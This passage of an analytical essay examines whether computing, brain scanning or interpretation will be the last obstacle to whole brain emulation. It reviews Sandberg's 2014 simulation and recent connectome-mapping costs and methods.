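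Hanson reached a similar conclusion in his post "Bad Emulation Advance". According to *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, his argument favours research on modelling cells, ideally at the expense of research on faster hardware. Differential technological development is the broader idea of speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones.

The policy could help even if computing never became the last obstacle. In the invented example used earlier, computing is ready in 2040, scanning in 2045 and interpretation in 2060, and the price halves every 2.5 years. A million dollars would buy 256 emulations when emulation arrived in 2060. If extra funding brought interpretation forward by ten years, a million dollars would buy only 16 on arrival. If interpretation were ready by 2040, emulation would arrive in 2045, once scanning was ready, and a million dollars would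 buy four.

But the money has to go to the field that is furthest behind. In the same example, faster scanning alone would leave the overhang as large as before. A funder therefore needs to know which field is furthest behind and to act early enough. If computers are already powerful enough for a human emulation, money can only shorten the wait, because computing can no longer come last.

The OpenWorm discussion also touched on how much a donor can achieve. The person who started it had pledged $250 to the project. One participant concluded that OpenWorm couldn't compete with the BRAIN Initiative, the American government's neuroscience programme, which he put at $3 billion. He also thought that if it was so hard to tell whether emulation research was good or bad, donors could probably find better uses for their money.

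OpenWorm's coordinator gave a different reason to support the project. He wrote that somebody would probably do this kind of work eventually, and that if the public didn't fund it, a private owner might keep the results. This argument is about the first team's lead, and it could hold even if the project didn't make emulation arrive any sooner.

### What partial success could do for AI

The main objection to speeding up interpretation is that AI developers could use the results long before anyone could emulate a person. Engineers might need only one good idea about how the brain learns to be able to build a better learning machine, whereas scientists have to get nearly everything right to emulate someone. Developers call AI *neuromorphic* if it borrows some of the brain's principles without copying any particular brain.

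Bostrom wrote in 2014 that efforts at emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a distorted, roughly human mind. According to Eth (2017), he also considered neuromorphic AI the least safe of three routes to human-level AI, the others being emulation and AI designed from scratch. One reason given is that neuromorphic AI would be messier than AI designed from scratch. It would also lack the main attraction of an emulation, which is starting with the character of a known person.

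If Bostrom is right, the order in which computing, scanning and interpretation mature matters less than it seems. A project that sped up interpretation to keep emulations from arriving suddenly might instead cause a different technology to arrive early.

Sandberg had anticipated the objection in *Why early singularities are softer*. He agreed that emulation research might produce insights that set off progress in AI, but considered this a relatively good outcome. He thought AI was held back by missing insights, so it would then arrive while hardware was still scarce. He thought such AI would be harder to make safe than emulations, but developers would have more time to try.

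This reply is weaker now than it was in 2010, because it depends on the insights arriving before computers become cheap, and each year of hardware progress makes that less likely. It also assumes that a gradual arrival is fairly safe. In the OpenWorm discussion, one participant argued that better simulations of cells would lead only to a very gradual transition, and that starting earlier would make a sudden one even less likely. His opponent objected that people could also acquire a weapon gradually and find it harder to control as it grew more powerful.

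Byrnes gives a different reply, which treats scanning and interpretation separately. He compares the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to a machine-learning system, which consists of a learning algorithm and a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that the algorithm has adjusted during training. A connectome of the cortex would mainly record the parameters, which contain what a particular person has learned, and would offer only indirect evidence of how people learn. Better scanning should therefore give AI developers little help with the algorithm, which Byrnes would prefer them to discover later.

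He is more enthusiastic about early research into the hypothalamus and brainstem. He believes that these older parts of the brain contain the circuits behind human social instincts, and that AI developers will need to understand them if they want a brain-like AI to care about people. Because those circuits are numerous and irregular, he expects connectomes to be much more useful there than in the cortex.

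Byrnes doesn't think this would allow emulation to arrive before brain-like AI. In his view, anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it would already know enough to build the AI. But if complete human connectomes were already in storage, the two might arrive at nearly the same time, and with very good secrecy and some luck, emulations might exist for a few years before brain-like AI did.

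He also gives reasons why emulation could take years longer. Engineers who understood most of the brain could use artificial parts for the rest and still have a working AI, whereas an emulation needs the parts that the person had. Chips might also run the brain's algorithms best in a form quite unlike neurons. This wouldn't be a problem for AI, but somebody would have to translate an emulated person's memories into the new form, perhaps with losses.

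Byrnes's advice therefore conflicts with Hanson's. Hanson wanted faster progress on models of cells so that they wouldn't be ready last. Byrnes wants the scans to come early and the cortex's learning algorithm to be understood late, which makes it more likely that interpretation will come last, after both scans and computers are ready. But Byrnes worries mainly about AI arriving before anyone knows how to make it safe, and a delay in understanding the cortex would help with that.

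## What did Sandberg's simulation find about which one comes last?

Hanson's advice to speed up models of cells makes most sense if interpretation would otherwise come last, so it matters how likely each obstacle is to come last. Sandberg's 2014 paper is the only published attempt to estimate these probabilities. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks random values for the uncertain quantities and calculates the outcome. Sandberg simulated 100,000 futures. Among those in which emulation arrived, computing power came last in 56%, interpretation in 35% and scanning in 8%.

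Sandberg warns that these shares are "highly model-dependent". For example, when he used a different set of historical computer prices, interpretation came last more often than computing did.

### One run of the model

For each run, the program first draws a level of detail from a bell curve centred near detailed electrophysiology, the level that divides each neuron into electrical compartments. The curve has a spread of about one level in either direction, and Sandberg took its centre from the consensus at the Oxford workshop. The program then uses the roadmap's estimates to convert the level into a processing requirement, $C$.

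Next it draws a computer budget, $B$, between a million and a billion dollars. The draw is uniform in the logarithm, so a project is as likely to have between $1 million and $10 million as between $100 million and $1 billion. Half the projects have less than about $32 million.

The program also needs a future for the price of computing. It starts from historical data on how much computing a dollar bought, which Koh and Magee published in 2006. From these data it draws a random sample of the same size, in which some points appear several times and others not at all, and fits an S-shaped curve to the sample. The curve rises quickly for a while and then levels off, because Sandberg thought physical limits must eventually slow progress down. Each run gets its own sample and therefore its own curve. If $M(t)$ is the computing power that a dollar buys in year $t$, the computer is ready in the first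 year when

$$M(t) \cdot B \geq C$$

If the curve levels off too soon, that year never comes.

Scanning and interpretation share a starting date, which falls somewhere in the 30 years after 2014. Sandberg knew that some projects were already under way. The date marks a later shift, from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. Scanning then takes

$$T_{\text{scan}} = T_{\text{start}} + |D|, \qquad D \sim \mathcal{N}(10, 10^2)$$

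where $D$ comes from a normal distribution with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of ten. The bars mean that the program drops the minus sign from any negative draw. Sandberg chose ten years by comparison with the mapping of the human genome.

The delay for interpretation runs from the same starting date but has a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg calls it the hardest part to estimate. It depends on funding, on whether researchers happen to choose methods that suit the brain, and to some extent on luck and skill.

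The first emulation arrives once computing, scanning and interpretation are all ready. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one run the budget is $32 million, the computer is ready in 2046 and research starts in 2027. Scanning takes 12 years and interpretation takes 31, so scanning is ready in 2039 and interpretation comes last, in 2058. Emulation arrives that year. If the price of computing has fallen 64-fold between 2046 and 2058, the project can run 64 emulations. A million dollars buys two of them, so the overshoot is 2.

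### The dates

A quarter of the successful runs reach emulation before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Only 2.4% do so before 2040. Sandberg concludes that the probability of emulation could go from negligible to geopolitically relevant within a few decades.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives emulation a probability of about 50% by 2064 and credits the estimate to the 2008 roadmap. The estimate comes from the 2014 simulation, and it applies only if emulation ever arrives. In 20% of the runs it never does, because computing doesn't become cheap enough. When those runs are included, the chance is 40% by 2064 and doesn't reach 50% until the early 2070s.

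Emulation tends to arrive later in runs where computing comes last. This is partly because the simulation requires research on scanning and interpretation to start within 30 years, and partly because in some runs the price curve for computing only just reaches the requirement as it flattens out. Many of the latest arrivals are therefore gradual, because computing was the last obstacle. Shulman and Sandberg expected the reverse for AI, with a late arrival being abrupt.

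In some runs of the simulation, emulation arrives early because a coarse model of the brain is enough. In others, it requires a finer model but still arrives early because the budget is large, research is fast or computing prices fall unusually quickly, so an early arrival doesn't imply that the brain is easy to compute.

### The overshoot

When computing comes last, the project spends its whole budget on one emulation, so the overshoot is between 0.001 and 1. This range follows from the budget limits and would change with them. Computing comes last in 56% of successful runs, so in most successful runs a million dollars buys at most one emulation when the technology arrives.

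The other runs vary enormously. Sandberg plots each run by its date and overshoot. In the densest part of the plot, which contains half of the points, the overshoot is below 1,000, but there is a very long tail beyond it. His figures appear to put a quarter of the runs above several billion emulations per million dollars and a tenth above $10^{16}$. The largest values occur when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after decades of falling prices. Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible such cases are.

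Figures like $10^{16}$ emulations per million dollars probably deserve very little weight. At that price, a million dollars would buy more than a million emulations for every person alive. If each used one watt, far less than a living brain does, together they would need about 3,000 times the world's present electricity output.

The highest price curves go beyond known physics. In the median curve, a dollar buys $7.7 \times 10^{20}$ MIPS in 2100, where one MIPS is a million instructions per second. The 90% range runs from $1.3 \times 10^{9}$ to $3.0 \times 10^{46}$ MIPS, a spread of 37 orders of magnitude. Sandberg cites an estimate that a computer storing its bits in individual atoms could perform at most about $10^{40}$ operations per second per kilogram. At the top of his range, a dollar would have to buy about three billion tonnes of such a machine. He let the data determine where each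 curve levels off, but data from the early part of an S-curve barely constrain that level.

The model also leaves out the cost of electricity. Sandberg estimated energy use separately, by extending the historical improvement in computing per joule, and some runs count as successes even though a single emulation would need more than the world's current electricity production. He treated energy efficiency and computer prices as unrelated, although he thought they would probably improve together. Beyond 2050, many of his efficiency curves approach or pass the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Computers could then keep improving at that rate only if engineers learned to compute without erasing bits.

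We therefore can't use the tail to estimate how many emulations to expect. But in this model, an overshoot in the hundreds or thousands can happen without impossible computers, as long as the breakthrough in scanning or interpretation comes some years after computing is ready.

### Three price curves

The first versions of the paper used price data that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001. Sandberg moved the results from those data to an appendix and added a second appendix in which the price of computing falls exponentially without levelling off.

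| | S-curve, Koh and Magee's data | S-curve, Nordhaus's data | Plain exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival, if it happens | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Runs that never have enough computing | 20% | 51% | None, given enough time |
| Computing last | 56% | 32% | Generally |
| Interpretation last | 35% | 51% | Seldom |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | Seldom |

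With Nordhaus's data, computing per dollar levels off much lower, and its median for 2100 is about a trillionth of the median with Koh and Magee's data. Computing comes last less often with Nordhaus's data (32%) than with Koh and Magee's (56%), although one would expect the lower level to make it come last more often.

This is because the shares in the last three rows must cover only the runs in which emulation arrives. With Nordhaus's data, 51% of all runs fail for lack of computing, so computing could hardly account for just 32% if the shares covered every run. Multiplying each share by the success rate converts it to a share of all runs.

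| Share of all runs | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing never sufficient | 20% | 51% |
| Computing last | 45% | 16% |
| Interpretation last | 28% | 25% |
| Scanning last | 6% | 8% |

Computing is the main obstacle in about two thirds of the runs with either dataset. But with Nordhaus's data, computing never becomes sufficient in most of those runs, so they are left out of the shares. This probably also helps to explain why emulation seems to arrive slightly earlier with the more pessimistic data, since the runs with the hardest requirements are the most likely to be left out.

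Asking how suddenly emulation would arrive assumes that it does arrive, so the right shares to use are those among successful runs. But these shares can't show that computing is becoming less of an obstacle, because a more pessimistic forecast for computers can make a sudden arrival look more likely simply by removing gradual arrivals from the successful runs.

An exponential curve has no ceiling, so every run eventually succeeds, but the median date moves half a century later. Sandberg explains that a single exponential has to fit both the slow early decades of computing and the faster progress after 2000, so it rises much more slowly than the S-curves do before they flatten. With the exponential, computing is generally the last obstacle to fall, and the overshoots are mild.

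Sandberg could have got an earlier date by fitting separate exponentials to different periods. But the forecast would then depend on where he put the break, and putting it near the end of the data could give him almost any rate of progress. A faster exponential would also make computing less of a constraint, so the result would depend more on scanning and interpretation, which he knew least about.

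### Why scanning so seldom comes last

With both S-curves, interpretation comes last more often than scanning, by about four to one with Koh and Magee's data and three to one with Nordhaus's. This result mostly reflects the delays that Sandberg chose.

If interpretation had the same ten-year mean as scanning but kept its standard deviation of 30, and we still dropped the minus sign from negative draws, its median delay would be about 21 years, compared with between ten and eleven for scanning. Interpretation would finish after scanning in roughly 72% of runs. The wide spread is enough to produce this result, because a delay can be 60 years longer than the mean but can't fall below zero.

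Computing then widens the gap between scanning and interpretation, because either can come last only if it takes longer than computing, and very long delays nearly always occur in interpretation. A delay of more than 40 years would be quite ordinary for interpretation but three standard deviations above the mean for scanning.

Sandberg chose the wider spread because interpretation, unlike scanning, has no obvious past projects to compare it with. That is a good reason to be more uncertain about interpretation, but a weaker reason to expect it to take longer. In the model, however, being more uncertain about interpretation also means expecting it to take longer.

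A later starting date makes computing less likely to be last, because it delays scanning and interpretation relative to computing. It doesn't affect whether scanning or interpretation finishes first, since they begin together.

### Missing links and a suspicious unit

Sandberg describes the model as largely a combination of "the author's own guesses", to be taken "with a great deal of salt". He published it to make the assumptions explicit, so that others could replace them. He released it as a Future of Humanity Institute working paper rather than a journal article. Several of the model's simplifications affect the order in which the obstacles fall, but not all in the same direction.

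Some of the model's assumptions make computing look like a bigger obstacle than it is. The model leaves out slow emulations, which could come sooner. It also caps the budget at a billion dollars. If that cap grew with the economy at 2% a year, it would be ten times as large after about 116 years, and would eventually pay for any finite requirement even if prices had stopped falling. The 20% of runs that never succeed therefore depend on assuming both that the price of computing reaches a floor and that the cap never rises. Sandberg himself questions the first assumption, since a sufficiently rich civilisation might be able to afford vast amounts of computing. He says the 20% shouldn't count as a serious estimate of the chance of failure.

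Other simplifications make scanning arrive earlier in the model. It sets no budget for scanning, so a scanner is ready as soon as the engineering is, whatever it costs. The level of detail also changes only the computing requirement. A run that needs protein concentrations requires much more computing, but its scanner takes the same ten years or so as one that records only the shapes of cells. Finer detail would probably make scanning harder too, so scanning ought to come last in some of the runs where the model puts computing last.

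The model also has no feedback between scanning and interpretation, although Sandberg expected good scanning to speed up neuroscience and vice versa. Adding this feedback would bring both dates forward and so make computing come last more often. But scanning and interpretation could also delay each other. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue from 2023 between Sandberg, the researcher David Dalrymple and others, one participant worries that researchers won't manage to check simulations against living tissue and use the results to correct their scans and models. When a simulation disagrees with the tissue, the fault may lie in the program, the scan or the original recording, or the scanner may have missed something that nobody knew was important. In that last case, interpretation can't be finished until someone builds a new kind of scanner.

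Sandberg may also have made a mistake with units. He writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than $10^{27}$ MIPS, which he says corresponds roughly to modelling the brain's proteins. That is $10^{33}$ instructions a second. The roadmap's estimates for a human brain, as Zanichelli and colleagues report them, run from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ operations a second, and models of proteins are not the most demanding kind. If "MIPS" is a slip in the text, the results stand. If the program compared the roadmap's operations per second with a price curve in millions of instructions per second, it required a million times too much computing. With prices halving every 2.5 years, that would make the computer arrive about fifty years too late in the simulation, and the 56% would be much too high. Anyone who reruns the model should check this first.

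### Which inputs have changed since 2014

Nobody seems to have published such a rerun. In *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, a report on a meeting near Oxford, Duettmann and Sandberg (2023) wrote that they knew of no comprehensive evaluation of emulation since the 2008 roadmap, so Sandberg evidently didn't count his own simulation as one. He had suggested which of its assumptions to revisit, and there is now some evidence on most of them.

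Sandberg wanted to check the starting date against the progress of the large neuroscience programmes then just beginning, such as the European Union's Human Brain Project. That project ended in 2023. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, one respondent cites part of it as work that "ultimately failed to deliver" on its ambitions. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation, which doesn't seem like an industrial effort. If every starting year from 2014 to 2044 was equally likely, the average was 2029. If the shift to an industrial effort hasn't happened by late 2026, the average of the remaining years is about 2035. Scanning and interpretation would then both arrive six years later, while the date for computing wouldn't change, so computing would come last less often.

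The disappointments of the Human Brain Project might also suggest a longer delay for interpretation, but only weakly, since a project can fail because of poor management or an unrealistic schedule. And *Futures with Digital Minds* lists scanning and computing as the constraints on emulation, not the lack of good models of neurons.

Machine learning has sped up one part of interpretation, tracing cells through the images. According to a participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, deep learning began to make this substantially faster in 2017. The participants expected experiments, and working out what a model is missing, to be much harder to automate. The average delay for interpretation may therefore be shorter than it looked in 2014, but the long delays that so often make it the last obstacle to fall are still possible.

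AI could also link dates that are independent in the model. If cheaper computers produce better AI, and better AI speeds up neuroscience, then runs with very cheap computing should also have shorter delays for interpretation. The most extreme overshoots require both cheap computing and a long delay, so they would become rarer.

Estimates for scanning since 2014 differ mainly about cost. Duettmann and Sandberg report that Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome told the 2023 workshop that someone could scan a whole human brain, including every synapse, within a year for less than $100 million. Participants in the online dialogue calculated much higher figures. Imaging a brain in ten years with light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin layer of tissue at a time, would take about 600,000 machines at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. Powerful X-ray sources called synchrotrons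 might do it for $3 billion, but they reveal much less about which proteins are present. If scanning had the same billion-dollar limit as computing, McIntyre's project could go ahead, but the other two would have to wait for cheaper equipment. A ten-year delay may still be right for the engineering, but a model with a scanning budget would make scanning come last more than 8% of the time.

The evidence on the level of detail also matters more for scanning than for computing. One participant in the dialogue was about 70% confident that identifying the proteins in neurons' membranes would be an obstacle, and about 30% confident for glia. Another thought that glia might need a lot of memory but less processing, because they seem to work slowly. If so, a scanner would have to record more than the shapes of cells, while the computer might need only modestly more power. The 2014 model can't represent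 this case, because in it more biological detail always requires a bigger computer but doesn't make scanning harder.

The price of computing affects the result most and is the easiest input to update. Sandberg was already recommending newer processor data in 2014, when his main dataset was eight years old. The S-curves and the plain exponential differ largely in whether they project that the rapid progress after 2000 continues, and we can now check this against about twenty more years of prices.

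## Is scanning likely to finish last?

Scanning came last in only 8% of the successful runs in Sandberg's simulation, but he assumed that it would take about ten years and set no limit on its cost. Since 2014, researchers have mapped the brains of a female and a male fruit fly, and several groups have begun on the mouse. The speed and cost of these projects are better evidence than his assumptions, and they give a rough idea of what it would take to scan a person.

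### From a dead brain to a wiring diagram

Technicians preserve a brain chemically, then cut it into extremely thin sections or swell it with a gel, depending on the microscope. After imaging, software lines up the pictures and traces each neuron through them, and people check the tracing. Strictly speaking, tracing is the first step of interpretation, but connectome projects pay for it together with imaging, so most published costs cover both.

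Tracing software can split one neuron into several pieces, or merge pieces of different neurons into one. According to Schons, correcting these errors takes a person 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron, but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches. Balwit's *Barcoding Brains* reports that mapping the female fly's brain cost over $40 million, about 95% of which went on this proofreading.

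Better computers make it easier to trace neurons. In 1971, the British laboratory that mapped the first worm had a large computer for the job. Gerry Rubin, then a student there, recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the team took about two years to realise it was far too weak. They traced the neurons by hand instead, using coloured markers on photographic prints. Because cheaper computing makes tracing cheaper, scanning can't fall behind computing quite as easily as the overhang argument assumes, though cheaper computing helps much less with cutting, swelling and imaging the tissue.

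### Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy

An electron microscope gives sharp grey pictures of the shapes of cells. Electrons don't travel far through tissue, so the sections must be about 30 nanometres thick, a few thousand times thinner than a sheet of paper.

Expansion microscopy avoids such thin sections. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water, which makes the tissue expand to as much as about twenty times its original size in each direction. Light microscopes can't separate features closer together than about 200 nanometres, but after a twentyfold expansion, that distance corresponds to 10 nanometres in the original brain. Antibodies carrying coloured dyes can then show where particular proteins are.

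Most of the figures below are rough estimates from the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition, whose author calculated them with the help of Claude, an AI model. LICONN is the most advanced version of expansion microscopy for tracing every neuron in a piece of tissue.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 10 nm or finer | About 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth (LICONN) |
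| Brain tissue per machine per year | About 3 to 6 mm³ | About 1.3 mm³ (LICONN) |
| Price of a microscope | Up to $10 million | A few hundred thousand dollars |
| Proteins visible | One or two, with special labelling | Four to six per pass, up to 20 in repeated passes |

LICONN is slower per machine than electron microscopy, but its machines are much cheaper. Its bigger advantage is that it can show chemical differences, such as those between receptors that look alike under an electron microscope.

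X-rays might eventually be faster than either method. Zanichelli and colleagues describe SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten synchrotron facilities that has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre per minute. At that speed, imaging a human brain would take a little over two years, but the resolution is only 300 nanometres, far too coarse to show synapses. According to *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026), swelling the tissue twentyfold would in theory improve this to 15 nanometres.

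However, the swollen brain would have 8,000 times its original volume. Even at SYNAPSE's planned speed of 0.2 cubic millimetres per second, imaging it would take about 1,500 continuous years. The method is also at an early stage, since the experiments in the 2026 paper were designed only to produce enough contrast to reveal cell bodies.

### The maps so far

Biologists have mapped about ten roundworms since the 1980s. A female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, followed in 2024. In September 2026, Google and biologists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons. Reports differ on how long the male fly's map took. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives about four years, and the Russian article *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026) gives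 about ten, perhaps because its figure includes work on the methods.

The larval zebrafish brain will probably be the next to be fully mapped. Researchers have imaged the whole brain several times, and software has traced the neurons, but people still have to correct the results. Schons expected a finished map in 2026. *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a Portuguese-language article about the male fly, describes the zebrafish map as still under construction.

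The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and more than 150 scientists spent over seven years mapping it, according to *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, from the NIH, the American government's medical research agency. The NIH has since funded a project to image ten cubic millimetres. A whole mouse brain is 50 times larger than that, according to the grant record, *BRAIN CONNECTS*.

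Nobody has yet published a complete mouse connectome. The start-up Eon Systems has the most ambitious plan, which is to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company would presumably need a connectome first, so it would have to scan the brain much faster than any public project has planned to. The NIH hopes its programme will have the infrastructure for a whole mouse connectome by 2033.

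The largest human sample, which a surgeon removed while treating a patient for epilepsy, is also about a cubic millimetre. That is less than a millionth of a brain, yet the images fill 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes). Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but proofreaders had fully corrected only 104 of them when the researchers released the data.

### Why a mouse has become cheaper

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent maps of small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost $86 billion. To map one for a billion dollars, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

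These averages combine species, but a mouse neuron takes about a hundred times as long to proofread as a fly neuron. Schons estimates that proofreading a mouse neuron costs about $1,000, so a falling price for flies and fish doesn't mean that the price for mice has reached $100.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a whole mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading, according to Schons. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years, and the whole project might take 17 years. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million might be enough, although elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions. The lower figure matches a target that E11 Bio, a non-profit research group, has set for itself, so it is better read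 as a goal than as an independent forecast.

Three inventions account for most of the change. PATHFINDER, a program from Google, reduces the cost of proofreading. It learned what real neurons look like, including how they curve and branch, from thousands of corrected examples. When tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores how plausible the resulting neuron is and rejects many of the mistakes that people previously had to find. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's proofreading estimate of $7–21 billion would fall to roughly $90–260 million, similar to the cost of imaging. The total would be about $300–560 million, so reaching $100 million would also require cheaper imaging.

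LICONN might make scanning faster, because it lets light microscopes trace densely packed neurons. Other light microscopes have already imaged entire mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, but at lower resolution. The speedup depends on someone combining LICONN's resolution with the speed of those light microscopes.

E11 Bio wants to make neurons easier to tell apart before any software traces them. It uses harmless viruses to deliver genes for small protein tags into the brain. Each neuron makes a random selection of the tags, and dyed antibodies turn that selection into a colour barcode. If two fragments on either side of a gap have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron. Balwit puts the number of possible barcodes at more than 100,000. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so hundreds may share a barcode, but the software only has to distinguish neurons that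 pass close to each other. It isn't yet known how much proofreading this will save.

### A human brain in microscope-years

The human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. The memo assumes that a fast electron microscope records 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second. If each voxel is 10 nanometres wide, a cubic millimetre contains $10^{15}$ of them, and a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres needs

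$$\frac{1.2\times10^{6} \times 10^{15}}{(2\times10^{8}) \times (3.15\times10^{7})} \approx 190{,}000 \text{ microscope-years}$$

where $3.15\times10^{7}$ is the number of seconds in a year. At Wellcome's slightly slower rate, the figure would be 240,000. A project that wanted to finish in ten years would need about 20,000 of the fastest electron microscopes.

The memo bases its estimate for expansion microscopy on a LICONN experiment that imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, imaging a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Some light-sheet microscopes already record voxels 56 times faster, but at lower resolution than LICONN. Combining that speed with LICONN's resolution would reduce the time to about 16,000 microscope-years. Nobody has built such a system, and it might be slower than this estimate.

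The memo estimates that the electron-microscope scan would cost around $100 billion and the optimised expansion scan around $4 billion. Schons estimates about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that. Schons's $100 billion differs from the memo's $4 billion mostly because the methods differ. Schons multiplies the cost of a first mouse connectome at current equipment prices by about a thousand, so the estimate includes storage, computing and tissue processing as well as microscopes. The memo counts the microscopes needed for a system that doesn't exist yet and omits some other costs.

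A third source, *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026), suggests that both of the memo's prices are too low. Its table lists how many voxels various microscopes record per dollar, to the nearest factor of ten or so. Dividing the $1.2\times10^{21}$ voxels in a human brain by those figures gives the following costs.

| Microscope | Voxels per dollar | Cost of imaging a human brain once |
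|---|---|---|
| Multi-beam electron microscope | $10^{9}$ | $1.2 trillion |
| Beam-deflection electron microscope | $6.5\times10^{9}$ | $185 billion |
| Photoemission electron microscope | $2\times10^{10}$ | $60 billion |
| Fast light-sheet microscope with expanded tissue | $10^{11}$ | $12 billion |

The price in the last row assumes the resolution problem is solved, and it is still three times the memo's. The two middle rows show that electron microscopy is improving too, so a human scan may not depend entirely on expansion.

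The memo also needs checking line by line. One of its appendices, which Claude largely wrote, says that a one-millimetre block of brain would be about 16 centimetres wide after expansion. A sixteenfold expansion would make it 1.6 centimetres wide, so the appendix overstates the volume of gel a thousandfold. The mistake affects only the estimate of floor space, but it's a good reason not to rely on any single number in the memo.

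Proofreading could cost more than all the imaging. Experts spent 3.5 hours per neuron on the human sample, and at that rate 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours. Cutting the time 80-fold would still leave nearly 4 billion hours, or a year's work for almost two million people. Schons and the memo both predict that software will do nearly all of this work. If it doesn't, laboratories could have images of a complete human brain for years without having its connectome.

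### Engineering that money can speed up

Scanning may not finish last, because more money would make it faster. For example, 16,000 microscopes could do in one year what 4,000 would do in four. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that technicians can work on fixed tissue for as long as they like, whereas researchers recording brain activity have to keep the brain alive and can reach only part of it. They consider mapping a mammal's brain difficult but see no fundamental limit like the one that seems to apply to recording its activity.

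Going from a fly brain to a mouse brain may also be harder, in relative terms, than going from mouse to human. A mouse brain is about 6,500 times the size of a fly's, according to E11 Bio (2024), while a human brain is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's. A laboratory that had mapped a mouse brain cheaply would already have the methods to map a human one, and would mainly need to scale them up.

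Carboncopies, a group that promotes research on emulation, thinks the dominant challenge has shifted away from structural scanning because scanning has advanced so far. But Forrest Collman, a neuroscientist who worked on the mouse sample, told The New York Times (2025) that scanning a human brain seemed "outside the range of what is possible" for now. The two views are compatible if interpretation takes several more decades, because scanning won't be the last obstacle as long as it is ready before then.

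If scanning did finish last, the work would at least be hard to miss. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the necessary facilities to semiconductor factories. According to the memo, manufacturers make only a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds each year, so an order for 16,000 would transform the industry. The memo's estimate of the peak workforce is 1,500 to 4,000 people.

### Why a scan might still be late

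Some of the work can't go any faster. Expanding and staining one block of tissue takes four or five days, mostly spent waiting for chemical reactions. Technicians can process thousands of blocks at once, but they can't go back to the intact brain if they later discover that a stain failed or the resolution was too low. A careful team would therefore practise on at least one whole mouse brain, and probably on several.

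Labeling molecules could also multiply the imaging time. Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of different molecular labels. If each pass showed five proteins, imaging a hundred would take 20 passes, and the 16,000 microscope-years would become 320,000. Current methods can show only about 20 proteins in the same tissue. Scanning could then be the last obstacle to fall for purely technical reasons, even if mapping the wiring alone had become routine.

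Lack of money is the more likely cause of delay. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that the world has spent about half a billion dollars a year on basic neuroscience over the past two decades. At that rate, a $12 billion scan would cost as much as 24 years of that spending. Funders would have good reason to wait if nobody could yet turn the scan into a working model.

Neuroscientists want a mouse connectome for its own sake, but even that funding is insecure. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reported that several teams lost money when the American government cut Harvard's grants. The NIH programme is still inviting proposals, with one deadline in February 2027. Some experts are also choosing other goals. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) says Davi Bock, whose laboratory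 took the 21 million images behind the female fly's map, has decided against looking for another "Mount Everest" to map. He now wants to use the technology for many smaller projects across biology.

If funders wait for interpretation, scanning will finish last, though perhaps only by a few years. Suppose neuroscientists have a working method, tested on mice, in 2060, and the human scan takes until 2065. If the cost of an emulation halves every 2.5 years, as in the earlier examples, a million dollars that would have bought 256 emulations in 2060 buys 1,024 in 2065. Most of the surplus would have built up while everyone waited for interpretation.

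If scanning finishes last, the cause seems more likely to be delayed funding than a failure to invent a good enough scanner. Sandberg's 8% is probably too low if it refers to the order in which the obstacles fall, but he may still be right that scanning would rarely cause a long delay.

### Storing scans or brains in advance

A rich donor could pay for human scans before anyone knew how to use them, but the images would be expensive to store. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for one brain, where a zettabyte is a billion terabytes. The best compression they describe would shrink this by a factor of up to 128, to around 20 million terabytes. At the memo's cloud storage price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the compressed images would cost roughly $5 billion a year, although a purpose-built data store should be much cheaper.

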